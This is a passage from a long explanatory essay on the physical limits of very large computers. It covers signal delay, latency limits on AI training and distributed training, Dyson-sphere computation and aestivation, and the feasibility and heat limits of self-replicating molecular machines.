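| Machine | Width | Signal speed | Time per step | Crossing time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
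| Small chip | 1 cm | A tenth of light speed | 1 nanosecond | 0.3 |
| Human brain | 10 cm | 100 metres per second | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Lloyd's solid kilogram | 10 cm | Light speed | 10^-15 seconds | 300,000 |
| Earth-sized ball of 2-gigahertz processors | 12,700 km | Light speed | 0.5 nanoseconds | 85 million |

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a rough range of 0.1 to 10 for the brain's figure, because delays between brain regions vary from a few to a hundred milliseconds.

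A machine with one-nanosecond steps would take them a million times faster than the brain does. If its signals travelled at the speed of light, three million times faster than nerve signals, it would have the same relative delay as the brain at a width of 30 centimetres. At the speed assumed for chip wires, that width would shrink to 3 centimetres. A machine that kept the brain's pace but used light for its signals could be 300 kilometres wide.

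### Why there is no single maximum size

If every part of a computer must receive a signal from every other part n times a second, the computer can be at most c/n wide, where c is the speed of light. If each signal also needs a reply before work can continue, the limit is half that.

| How often the parts must agree | Greatest width |
|---|---|
| 2 billion times a second | 15 cm |
| 1 million times a second | 300 m |
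| 1,000 times a second | 300 km |
| 25 times a second | 12,000 km, slightly less than the Earth's diameter |
| Once a second | 300,000 km, most of the way to the Moon |

The right value of n depends on the job. Computers searching for an encryption key need to communicate only when they divide up the possible keys and when one of them finds it, so delay hardly matters. In a weather simulation, each patch of air affects only its neighbours from one moment to the next. Processors for neighbouring patches have to exchange results at every step, but they can sit side by side, so the whole machine can be any size.

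By contrast, a job whose steps must run in sequence gains nothing from extra processors, and it would run more slowly if its data had to keep crossing the planet.

### Links take up the space

In *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999), Sandberg designed a planet-sized computer called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021) gives its mass as 1.8 times the Earth's and describes a surrounding shield that blocks radiation and carries the radiators, with fusion reactors outside the shield.

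The processors and memory fill only the outermost 1.35 kilometres. Optical links take up the rest, more than 99.9% of the volume, even though only 1% of the connections are long-range. The outer layer is still about as large as all the Earth's oceans.

Geometry explains why the layer is so thin. If a machine doubles in width and its processors are packed as densely as before, it has eight times as many processors and each long link is twice as long, so the links need 16 times the space. The machine has only eight times the space, so it can fit only four times as many processors. The number of processors therefore grows with the machine's surface area, and the layer they fill is equally thick in a machine of any size.

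This removes the extra benefit that reversible computers get from size. Under Earley's rule, a reversible machine twice as wide can compute up to 5.7 times as fast, but only if the number of devices grows with volume. If the number grows only with area, the gain is fourfold, the same as for an irreversible machine. A designer could recover some of the loss by choosing jobs that need fewer long links.

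Coolant pipes also push processors apart. The formula in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* implies that pipes would fill more than 99% of a spherical computer with a radius of one kilometre if its processors ran at full speed. At 3% of full speed, the processors would give off a thousandth of the heat and could fill 86% of the sphere.

### How delay limits AI training

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. During training, the computer runs a batch of text through all the layers, works backwards through them to find how the model should change, makes the change, and starts the next batch with the changed model. The layers and batches must therefore be processed in order, however many chips the computer has.

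Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the largest training run that could finish in three months:

1. Each step takes at least about 9 microseconds. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds on an A100, the chip that preceded the H100, and exchanging results with other chips takes roughly as long again.
2. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 such steps for each batch, or 3.6 milliseconds.
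3. Three months is long enough for 2.2 billion batches. With 4 million tokens (fragments of words) in each, the model could train on 9 × 10^15 tokens.
4. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens per parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The largest model would therefore have about 4 × 10^14 parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOPs.

Adding chips cannot overcome this "latency wall". Efficiency starts to fall in much smaller training runs, at about 2 × 10^28 FLOPs, because the chips can't move data fast enough, though faster connections would help. In late 2024 the largest training runs were about a hundredth of that size and growing about fourfold a year.

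The wall is inversely proportional to the square of the delays, so making every step ten times faster would allow a run 100 times larger. Bigger batches or models with fewer layers would also allow larger runs, but beyond a certain batch size, adding more text hardly improves each change to the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. If batches can grow as fast as some experiments suggest, the wall could be as high as 3 × 10^36 FLOPs. A run of that size would need more energy than the world uses in a year.

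Most of the 9 microseconds comes from chips and network equipment, since light would cover 2.7 kilometres in that time. Distance would cause most of the delay if the machine were spread over the Earth. With 67 milliseconds for each of the 400 steps, the same formula gives a limit of only 4 × 10^23 FLOPs in three months, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If every site instead kept a complete copy of the model and exchanged results once per batch, 400 times less often, the limit would rise more than 100,000-fold to about 6 × 10^28 FLOPs, assuming unlimited bandwidth.

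### Training across distant sites

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, makes the exchanges even less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps, and then the sites combine their changes. Combining every 100 steps requires about a hundredth as many exchanges as combining after every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that exchanging less often somewhat reduces the quality of the merging.

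Google DeepMind (2026) reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Signal delay was a small part of the communication time, because a message crosses the country by fibre in about 20 milliseconds, while sending one full copy of such a model, at 16 bits per parameter, takes 38 to 96 seconds over those links. Bandwidth is an even tighter limit on home connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, only models of up to about 600 million parameters could synchronise within ten minutes.

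Google's method divides the model into 24 pieces and synchronises each piece once every 24 steps, without pausing training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the design as a choice between consistency, where every chip has the same version of the model, and availability, where training continues when some chips fail. The method gives up some consistency by letting a site that falls behind keep working from an older version, without making the others wait.

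The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or one failure about every 26 seconds. Chips split into eight loosely connected groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue, and test scores were about the same. The team found similar results for models of up to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

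*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further and drops the requirement that the sites ever hold identical copies of the model. Sites mix their copies with one another to keep the differences small. The chips spend less time waiting, but training becomes unstable if the differences grow too large.

### One agent or many?

Keith Henson's *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* argues that delay would break up a planet-sized mind. Henson, an engineer and early transhumanist, imagines people who run as software a million times faster than a brain. At light speed, a message to the far side of the Earth and back would seem to them to take about a day and a half, though Henson gives three days. If they wanted replies within what felt like two seconds, their whole community would have to fit within 300 metres, or within 30 metres if they ran ten times faster still. Henson therefore sees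 no future even for Moon-sized brains.

Signal delay limits back-and-forth conversation, which many organisations manage without. Magellan's expedition of 1519–1522, Henson's example of slow communication, sailed for three years without new orders from Spain. One ship completed the voyage, after some of the crews had mutinied and another ship had deserted. Distant parts of a computer could likewise follow a common plan for a long time, provided they kept the same goals.

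It is harder to say whether they would. Bradbury suggested in 1999 that a huge brain could divide itself and send the parts on different courses, and that after about five seconds they would differ enough to have interesting conversations. The training experiments show that copies can learn separately and still merge into one good model. But those copies were learning the same task, with short gaps between exchanges, and the researchers measured test scores, not whether the copies would keep the same goals.

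*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* proposes a hierarchy in which small groups of processors stay synchronized and the groups exchange messages more slowly. Running the whole machine more slowly would allow wider groups but would not necessarily unify the machine, because the lower heat output would also allow the machine to be larger. At 3% of full speed, a group could be about 30 times wider, but a machine cooled only from its surface could be 1,000 times wider. A machine of that size would contain about 30,000 times as many separate groups.

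Such a machine might still look like a single agent to people, because it could collect information from anywhere on the Earth's surface and send back a decision in about 134 milliseconds, less time than most people need to react to a light. During that delay, its fastest parts could do the equivalent of a day and a half of human thinking.

A lack of unity would not necessarily stop computers from spreading. In a comment on Henson's essay, Tim Freeman points out that small communities could fill the universe with computronium, even if they squabbled, if each founded more than one other like itself.

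## What would be gained by building the computer around a star?

A computer confined to the Earth's surface could shed the heat from only about 8 × 10^37 erasures per second at 300 K. One built all the way around the Sun could perform about 10^47 erasures per second.

### Dyson spheres and Matrioshka brains

A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical swarm of satellites that surrounds a star and catches most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers could look for one by the infrared heat it would give off.

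Bradbury's Matrioshka brain is a set of Dyson spheres nested like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight and gives off waste heat. The next shell out is cooler, so it can run on that heat, and it gives off its own heat at a lower temperature. Bradbury estimated that a single shell would use about 30% of the star's power and a full nest would use 80–90%.

Each shell would be made of whatever material computes best at its temperature, so the computer could also use more of a solar system's elements. The outer shells could use superconductors, which carry current without resistance only when they are cold. A shell with the Sun's full power passing through it would have to be about 26 times as far out as the Earth, most of the way to Neptune, to stay as cold as liquid nitrogen (77 K). Bradbury expected the coldest layers of an old Matrioshka brain to become long-term storage.

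He preferred shells to a solid planet mainly because of the power needed to pump coolant through the planet. He had gathered indirectly that Drexler expected even a one-cubic-centimetre computer drawing 100 kilowatts to spend tens of percent of its power on pumping. Liquid helium that flows without friction might help, but only if the planet used far less power than the Sun puts out. If the machine were split into many small planets instead, each planet's waste heat would warm its neighbours.

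In a Matrioshka brain, heat moves outwards while most messages go inwards, where the paths are shorter. Bradbury still thought a compact machine could be quicker for some problems, since light takes 17 minutes to cross a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit.

### How much computation starlight can support

In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2023) calculated how many bits a Dyson sphere could erase. The star has power L, radius R* and surface temperature T*. The sphere has radius R and outer surface temperature T.

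1. **Energy.** The sphere has to radiate as much power as it absorbs. If a sphere with the Earth's mass tried to store the Sun's output instead, it would warm by about a degree every 16 seconds. Radiated power is proportional to R²T⁴, so T = T*√(R*/R).
2. **Entropy.** Thermal radiation with power L and temperature T carries 4L/3T of entropy per second. The starlight therefore brings in 4L/3T*, and the sphere sends out 4L/3T.
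3. **Erasures.** The difference between the two is the entropy that the computer can add. Each erased bit adds k ln 2, so dividing the difference by k ln 2 gives the number of erasures per second.

Substituting the temperature from step 1 gives the rate:

r = (4/3)(L/kT* ln 2)(√(R/R*) − 1).

For the Sun, L is 3.8 × 10^26 watts, T* is 5,772 K and R* is 696,000 kilometres, so the part before the last bracket is 9.2 × 10^45 per second. At the Earth's distance of one astronomical unit (AU), R is 215 times R*, and the last bracket is 13.7. The sphere could erase 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second at 394 K, or about 120 °C. That is 1.6 billion times the rate for the Earth's surface at 300 K. Drexler's rod-logic processor resets up to 10,000 bits per instruction, so the sphere could carry out about 10^43 instructions per second, ten times Bostrom's figure.

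With the factor of 4/3, each erasure takes only three-quarters of kT ln 2 of energy, which seems to break the Landauer limit. Wright explains that an ideal machine could release some of its heat into the colder part of the radiation, where an erasure takes less energy. A computer that used the full kT ln 2 for each erasure would still perform about 9.5 × 10^46 erasures per second.

Other practical losses are also modest. Wright assumes optical circulators, devices that send incoming and outgoing light along different paths, to keep the sphere from losing useful heat back towards the star. He also models a more ordinary heat engine, which wastes some energy because heat takes time to flow, and finds that this loss lowers the rate by about a fifth at 1 AU.

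A solid shell would be unstable, so a real sphere would have to be a swarm of satellites. If they followed random orbits, they would sometimes shade one another. Wright finds that such a swarm should orbit at about 70% of the radius of a shell with the same area. By his formula, it would then compute about 70% as fast.

The limit applies only to erasures, so reversible computers could perform many more operations.

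### Why a bigger sphere gains so little

| Radius | Temperature | Area compared with 1 AU | Erasures per second | Erasures per second per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 AU | 1,245 K | 0.01 | 3.4 × 10^46 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 1 AU | 394 K | 1 | 1.3 × 10^47 | 4.5 × 10^23 |
| 4 AU | 197 K | 16 | 2.6 × 10^47 | 5.8 × 10^22 |
| 30 AU (Neptune's orbit) | 72 K | 900 | 7.3 × 10^47 | 2.9 × 10^21 |

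A sphere at 4 AU has 16 times the area of one at 1 AU but performs only about twice as many erasures per second. Both catch all the Sun's light, so the larger one gains only by being colder. For large spheres of constant thickness, the erasure rate grows as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass adds about 19%.

Wright notes that a complete shell around the Sun at 1 AU, one centimetre thick, would need about the Earth's mass, which comes to 21 kilograms per square metre. Thinner satellites would need less, and at one kilogram per square metre, Mercury would provide enough matter. Two H100s on each square metre could use all the sunlight at that distance. Across the whole sphere, they would perform about 5 × 10^38 FLOPs per second, but they would run at 120 °C, which is rather hot for these chips.

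A builder without enough matter for a complete sphere should put the available matter close to the star. At 0.1 AU a satellite receives 100 times as much light as at 1 AU. Each erasure takes about three times as much energy there, but the satellite still performs about 27 times as many. For a single small satellite, the formula gives the highest rate at 1.8 solar radii from the Sun's centre, where the temperature would be 4,300 K. Tungsten would melt at that temperature, so in practice the best distance depends on how much heat the hardware can survive. Silicon chips would fail well below 1,245 K, the temperature at 0.1 AU, which rules out that distance for anything like present electronics.

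### Does nesting the shells help?

Suppose a builder adds a shell at 1 AU inside one at 4 AU. The inner shell performs 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second. The outer shell now receives radiation at 394 K instead of 5,772 K, so it can add less entropy, and its rate falls from 2.6 × 10^47 to 1.4 × 10^47. Together, the two shells perform exactly as many erasures per second as the outer shell did alone.

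This happens at any distance, because the total depends only on the temperatures of the incoming starlight and the outgoing heat. With the less efficient heat engines, the pair would make about a fifth fewer erasures than the single outer shell, because there is some waste each time heat is converted into work. Wright concludes that Matrioshka brains are not the best design for computers working at the Landauer limit.

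Nested shells can help hardware that uses far more energy than the limit, such as an H100. Running an H100 somewhere colder would barely reduce the energy it needs, so how much computing such chips can do depends mainly on the total power supplied to them, and nested shells can use the same energy several times. Wright calculates that five ideal shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K could supply their machines with 3.56 times the star's output, while a single shell could supply at most the output itself.

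The cold shells would have to be enormous, however. At 21 kilograms per square metre, the 100 K shell would need about 240 times the Earth's mass, or three-quarters of Jupiter's. The 10 K shell would need seven times the mass of the Sun. A builder with only planets for material might manage the first three shells, which would supply 2.2 times the star's output. Improving the chips could gain far more.

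Bradbury's 30% estimate for a single shell is close to the efficiency of good solar panels. An ideal engine at 1 AU could turn 93% of the sunlight into useful work.

### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

Empty space is now at 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and it gets colder as the universe expands. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue that a civilisation with a fixed store of energy should therefore save it until space is colder. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot season. If advanced aliens are doing this, that might explain why astronomers have not seen any.

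The proposed gain is a 10^30-fold reduction in the energy needed for each erasure. It would come in about 1.4 trillion years, when the background temperature reaches its minimum of 2.7 × 10^-30 K. The Earth's mass-energy would then be enough for about 2 × 10^94 erasures, a hundred times as many as the mass-energy of the observable universe would allow today.

The minimum temperature comes from the accelerating expansion of the universe. Dyson hoped in 1979 that a civilisation could think forever on a finite amount of energy by hibernating for more and more of the time. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, point out that this cannot work if the universe stops cooling.

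A working computer could not get near the minimum temperature, because it would heat itself. Sandberg and colleagues consider a computer the size of a supercluster, a group of galaxies hundreds of millions of light years across. Even if it used only one watt, it would stay at 2.8 × 10^-11 K. At 10^-30 K, it would have to wait about 10^17 years after each erasure for the heat to escape.

They consider 10^-8 K more realistic. Below that temperature, most errors come from quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier without the energy to climb over it, so further cooling does little to prevent them. The background will reach 10^-8 K in about 270 billion years. The gain over 3 K is a factor of 300 million.

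If protons decay after about 10^33 years, the civilisation would have to use its energy faster, which would keep the machine at about 8 millionths of a kelvin. The gain would then be about 400,000-fold. (The paper gives 10^80 erasures for this case, but its own figures for power, time and temperature imply about 10^90.)

### The case against waiting

Hanson, the physicist Jess Riedel and Charles Bennett, who devised the method for clearing a reversible computer's notes, argued that saving energy for the distant future would not support 10^30 times as much computing. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson illustrates the disputed claim with a charged battery or a tank of petrol that its owner saves for later.

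*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) treats negentropy as the scarce resource. Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy and the maximum entropy it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information at any time, whatever the temperature of the sky.

For example, if one litre of water is at 87 °C and another is at 27 °C, an ideal engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and releases the resulting heat into the cooler litre. By the time both litres reach 57 °C, the machine has erased about 3.6 × 10^24 bits. None of the heat has gone into space, so waiting for space to cool would not have raised the total.

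The warm water still contains all the energy, and its owner can use it again when the sky is colder. The arithmetic resembles that of Wright's nested shells. Suppose a battery supplies one joule for erasures now, and the heat goes into a large, well-insulated body at 300 K. That joule is enough for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. If the sky later cools to 10^-8 K, the stored heat can power 10^31 more. The total is exactly the number of erasures the battery could have powered if its owner had saved it until then.

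Bennett and colleagues trace the mistake to an assumption that all the entropy from computing has to go into the background radiation. A civilisation that releases heat there too early does lose the benefit of waiting, but the universe is full of matter far from equilibrium that could absorb the entropy instead.

They also reject the claim that cooling a computer must waste energy. A refrigerator uses up negentropy, but an ideal one could recover it by letting the cold part warm up again through an engine. Avoiding errors is a good reason to run a computer cold, but a civilisation could cool the computer without waiting for the universe to cool.

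Sandberg and colleagues were right that waiting for the sky to cool allows more computation once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has let it settle to a single temperature. The only temperature difference left to use is then between that matter and the sky. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, a body at 300 K with a constant heat capacity could support about 300 million times as many erasures with a sky at 10^-8 K as with one at 3 K.

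Using the temperature difference continuously as the sky cooled would waste nearly all of this gain. The number of erasures from each small drop in temperature is proportional to the square of the drop, so dividing the same overall drop into a thousand times as many steps gives a thousandth as many erasures in total.

Bennett and colleagues doubt whether even this late benefit would survive in a more realistic model of the universe, where the background radiation thins out and absorbs heat ever more slowly. By their argument, a civilisation also has more reason to expand early, because the matter it controls can store heat until the sky is colder. That makes long inactivity a poor explanation for why we see no aliens.

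A Dyson sphere immediately releases the energy it captures into space as heat, so that energy can't be used later, but starlight that isn't captured escapes into space anyway. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a star like the Sun radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, so a civilisation could run a Dyson sphere now and still have nearly all of the star's mass-energy left to use when the universe is colder.

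## How quickly could ordinary matter be turned into computers?

The top metre of the Earth's surface, including the seabed, weighs about 1.4 × 10^18 kilograms (5.1 × 10^14 square metres at 2,700 kilograms each). The world's steelmakers produce about 2 × 10^12 kilograms of steel a year. At that rate, processing the top metre into computers would take about 700,000 years. Doing it faster would require machines that make more machines.

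Suppose a one-kilogram machine can copy itself in a day from the matter around it, and every copy does the same. There are two machines after a day, about 1,000 after ten days and 2^50, or about 10^15, after 50 days.

| Doublings from one kilogram | Total first exceeds | At one doubling a day | At one every 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | The rod logic that would fill the Earth's heat budget at 300 K | 29 days | 8 hours |
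| 50 | A fifth of all living matter | 50 days | 14 hours |
| 75 | The Earth's crust | 75 days | 21 hours |
| 83 | The whole Earth | 83 days | 23 hours |

The size of the first machine hardly matters, since starting from a milligram instead of a kilogram adds only 20 doublings. The time each machine takes to copy itself matters far more. These times assume that nothing stops the growth, but each doubling needs as much material and energy as all the earlier ones put together. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that real copies would eventually wear out or be put to other work.

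### Molecular manufacturing

The 1,000-second figure is Drexler's estimate for molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build large products by bringing molecules together at exact positions under computer control. Drexler describes a desktop "nanofactory" in an exchange of letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts. Conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices, which would assemble them into bigger parts, and so on up to finished products, including more nanofactories.

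Small machines are fast because their parts travel shorter distances. An arm a millionth as long can repeat a movement a million times as often, so a factory of such arms can make a million times as much per kilogram of machinery. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes a molecular arm 100 nanometres long, with a few million atoms and about 100 moving parts.

In Drexler's design, an arm places about a million molecules a second. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimates that the simplest free-standing replicator would need two such arms and 70 million atoms. If each placement added one atom, the arms would finish a copy in 35 seconds, though Freitas allows 100.

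According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, however, a nanofactory would need a pure feedstock such as propane or acetylene, as well as electricity and cooling. To turn soil or rock into copies of itself, a machine would also have to mine, sort and purify its raw materials.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley argued in 2001 that an atom taking part in a reaction also pulls on its neighbours, so a machine would have to control all of them at once, with a "finger" for each. The fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, because they would be made of atoms too. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

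Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. The arm would hold a small reactive molecule, whose atoms would keep one another in place. Baum's article illustrates one way to add carbon to a surface:

1. The arm pushes a reactive pair of carbon atoms into a strained bond on the surface.
2. It twists a quarter of a turn, which breaks one of the two bonds that hold the pair to the tool.
3. It pulls away and breaks the other, leaving the carbon behind.

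This answers the point about stickiness, at least for that reaction, because the carbon bonds more strongly to the surface than to the twisted tool.

Smalley then made a better argument, that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the right one. Enzymes, the proteins that control reactions in cells, produce the right reaction by surrounding the molecules and guiding them through it. But enzymes need water, and nobody can make crystals of silicon or most metals that way. Smalley thought that only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably with a mechanical arm in a vacuum.

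Only chemical research can establish how many reactions molecular tools can carry out. In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration, founded by Freitas and Merkle, completed quantum-mechanical calculations for 65 reaction sequences using nine tools. In theory, these are enough to build diamond, carbon nanotubes and the tools themselves. The calculations are a serious reply to Smalley, but they cannot show that the reactions would work millions of times in a row.

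### Thermal motion and surface forces

The physicist Richard Jones accepted that molecular machines exist in cells, but doubted that engineers could build rigid ones that work like tiny clockwork. His post *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, on the blog Soft Machines, lists the problems and the research that might resolve them.

The first problem is surfaces, which make up most of a small part. The outer atoms of a tiny diamond can rearrange themselves into graphite, which would ruin a gear. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, reply that most nanodiamonds stay diamond if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap their surfaces. The blog post *The hard limits of hard nanotech* gives the example of adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice that melts at 270 °C and recrystallises unchanged. But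 adamantane is compact and unstrained, and Jones was more worried about the bent and strained shapes in Drexler's gears and bearings.

Heat also keeps every part shaking. Drexler calculated that the tip of an arm would stay within an atom's width of its target, but Jones points out that the arm's supports would shake too. *The hard limits of hard nanotech* replies that probe microscopes already position atoms at room temperature, but they do so from a large, heavy frame that a molecular arm would not have. As an example of how temperature affects errors, Freitas describes a ten-nanometre force sensor that would misread a small force 0.2% of the time at 300 K and 16% at 1,000 K.

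Friction might be worse than Drexler expected, since simulations of sliding diamond surfaces gave higher values. But Freitas and Merkle cite experiments in which surfaces slid with almost no friction because their atoms did not line up.

Of the problems Jones raised, contamination is the hardest for a machine that uses ordinary matter as raw material. The working parts would need a near-perfect vacuum, yet the machine would have to take in material from outside without letting in water or oxygen. Cells have pumps that select molecules, but those pumps are flexible and sometimes let the wrong molecule through. Jones asked for an atom-by-atom design of a rigid valve that would always keep the wrong molecules out. He also asked for an atom-by-atom design of Drexler's motor, which existed only in outline.

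Freitas and Merkle call the difficulties "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones thinks the idea of self-copying machines consuming the Earth is "probably wide of the mark", but he expects benefits from a more radical nanotechnology.

At the request of the US Congress, a National Research Council committee considered whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was feasible. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the committee concluded that simple self-assembly, in which parts drift together by themselves, was unlikely to produce complex objects in quantity. It could not reliably predict the range of possible reactions, error rate, speed or efficiency of more controlled methods, because nobody had done the experiments. According to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular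 manufacturing*, the committee described the theoretical work as "visionary engineering analysis". The committee sensibly recommended experiments, but the response has been small.

### What people have built so far

Researchers can place single atoms, but only slowly. In 1989 two IBM scientists spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2003 a group at Osaka University removed a single silicon atom from a surface by pressing on it with a microscope tip, and put an atom into an empty site.

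Carbon is harder because its bonds are strong, but Next Big Future's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* reports that researchers have moved hundreds of carbon pairs. Each of their tools is a cage-shaped molecule that holds a reactive pair under a protective cap. This is close to the kind of step that Drexler described and Smalley doubted, but it is still very far from factory production. At one pair a minute, a single microscope would take 67 years to place the 70 million atoms in Freitas's replicator.

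The Nanofactory Collaboration once suggested that complex medical robots might be possible by the 2020s, but nobody is close to making one. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical review on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the obstacles may be insurmountable. Hardly anyone has tried, which makes the lack of progress weaker evidence that the obstacles are insurmountable. The collaboration valued its members' time and equipment at $200,000 a year until 2007 and about $800,000 a year for the next three years. But Jones says the field received so little money because few scientists thought it had any chance of working.

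Machines that work in water have advanced further:

- **A molecular assembler.** In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in order. It takes about 12 hours for each one, while the equivalent machine in a bacterium adds 10 to 20 a second.
- **Self-copying DNA.** In 2017 researchers at New York University made small rafts of DNA that roughly doubled in number with each cycle of heating and ultraviolet light, for a total of seven million copies in 24 cycles. The researchers supplied all the parts.
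- **A DNA arm.** In 2018 a group in Munich built a 25-nanometre arm that an electric field can turn in milliseconds.
- **Designed proteins.** David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 2025 Baker's group reported new enzymes designed with the help of AI.

AI has helped most with proteins, which belong to the wet chemistry that Smalley thought could never make a computer chip. Drexler has long favoured starting with wet chemistry, using soft molecular machines to build stiffer ones. Jones doesn't see how anyone could move from soft machines to stiffer ones, because the two kinds need incompatible surroundings. It is still unclear how much sooner AI could bring about molecular manufacturing, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* found almost nobody studying the question in public.

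### What bacteria prove

Bacteria show that molecular machines can copy themselves quickly from simple ingredients. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, and the smallest have about the same mass as Freitas's replicator.

Bacteria also show that a doubling time alone is a poor guide to total growth. If a bacterium weighing 10^-15 kilograms and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. In practice they run out of food. After more than three billion years of evolution, all living things together weigh about a billionth as much as the planet.

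Bacteria do not prove that dry machines made of diamond can work, that a replicator can consume every material, or that one can build fast computers. Each species digests only certain substances, within a limited range of temperature and acidity. Some microbes live deep in rock on hydrogen and iron minerals, but these sources provide very little energy.

### Heat as a brake on replicators

Freitas studied how quickly replicators could consume all living things, a process he calls "global ecophagy" and others call "grey goo". He treats living matter as the main target because it supplies both carbon and energy. Rock supplies almost no energy. Its natural radioactivity releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while Drexler-style machines would need at least 100,000.

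Living matter has a mass of about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, 23% of it carbon. If copying speed were the only limit, a single replicator that copied itself in 100 seconds could convert it all in two to three hours. Distance would slow the spread, since replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would take more than three weeks to reach the far side of the world. A million starting points, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, would cut that to 40 minutes.

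Heat is harder to avoid. Drexler estimated that making a kilogram of product would release about 100 megajoules, so Freitas calculates the heat from converting all living matter as

(5 × 10^15) × (10^8) = 5 × 10^23 joules.

If the replicators kept the warming to 4 °C, this would take about 20 months. At a surface temperature of 300 K it would take about four months, and at the boiling point of water about two weeks. Above that temperature, the material they consume would boil or burn.

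At 300 K, the replicators would grow exponentially until they reached the heat limit in less than three hours, when they weighed 5 × 10^10 kilograms, or 0.001% of all living matter. After that, they could grow only linearly, at about 500,000 tonnes a second, however many of them there were.

Freitas probably overestimates the heat. Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules is per kilogram of finished product, but Freitas applies it to each kilogram of living matter, most of which would end up as sludge. If only the carbon became machines, the 20 months would shrink to about five. Living matter could not supply 5 × 10^23 joules in any case, because burning it all would release only about 10^23 joules.

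Other shortages would slow the replicators down. Drexler's designs contain 4–8% sulphur, while the human body contains 0.2%, so collecting enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. Designers could probably find substitutes for sulphur.

Freitas concluded that people would notice the warming early enough to respond, provided they kept watch and had similar technology. This is reassuring about an accident or a replicator trying to stay hidden, but noticing the warming would offer little protection against a builder that was willing to heat the planet and could finish in days or weeks.

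### The energy needed to take rock apart

A builder that wanted more than 10^15 kilograms would have to use rock. The commonest ingredient of the crust is silica, in which each silicon atom is bound to oxygen. Separating a kilogram of silica into silicon and oxygen takes at least about 15 megajoules, however good the machinery. For the top metre of the Earth's surface, treated as pure silica, that comes to

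(1.4 × 10^18) × (1.5 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^25 joules.

All the sunlight the Earth absorbs, 1.2 × 10^17 watts, would supply this energy in a little over five years. Supplying enough for the whole crust would take about 120,000 years.

These times could be too long, because a builder could use some minerals as they are. Glass and sapphire, for example, are oxides already. But real processes use more than the minimum, and turning raw silicon into working parts takes further energy. At Drexler's 100 megajoules per kilogram, the times would be:

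| Material | Mass (kilograms) | Time with all the absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Rod logic that would fill the heat budget at 300 K | 3.9 × 10^8 | A third of a second |
| All living matter | 5 × 10^15 | 7 weeks |
| Top metre of rock | 1.4 × 10^18 | 36 years |
| Accessible carbon | 7.5 × 10^19 | 2,000 years |
| Crust | 3 × 10^22 | 800,000 years |

Fusion would shorten the longer times, but the heat would still have to escape. With the surface at 1,000 K, processing the crust would take more than 3,000 years. Processing the rock would also release oxygen. The top metre contains about 6 × 10^17 kilograms of it, more than half as much as the air does now, and releasing it would make fires much harder to put out.

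Computers that erase information would reach their cooling limit near the top row of the table, so the energy needed to build them would hardly delay them. The lower rows matter for reversible computers and for computers spread through space.

### Robots and ordinary factories

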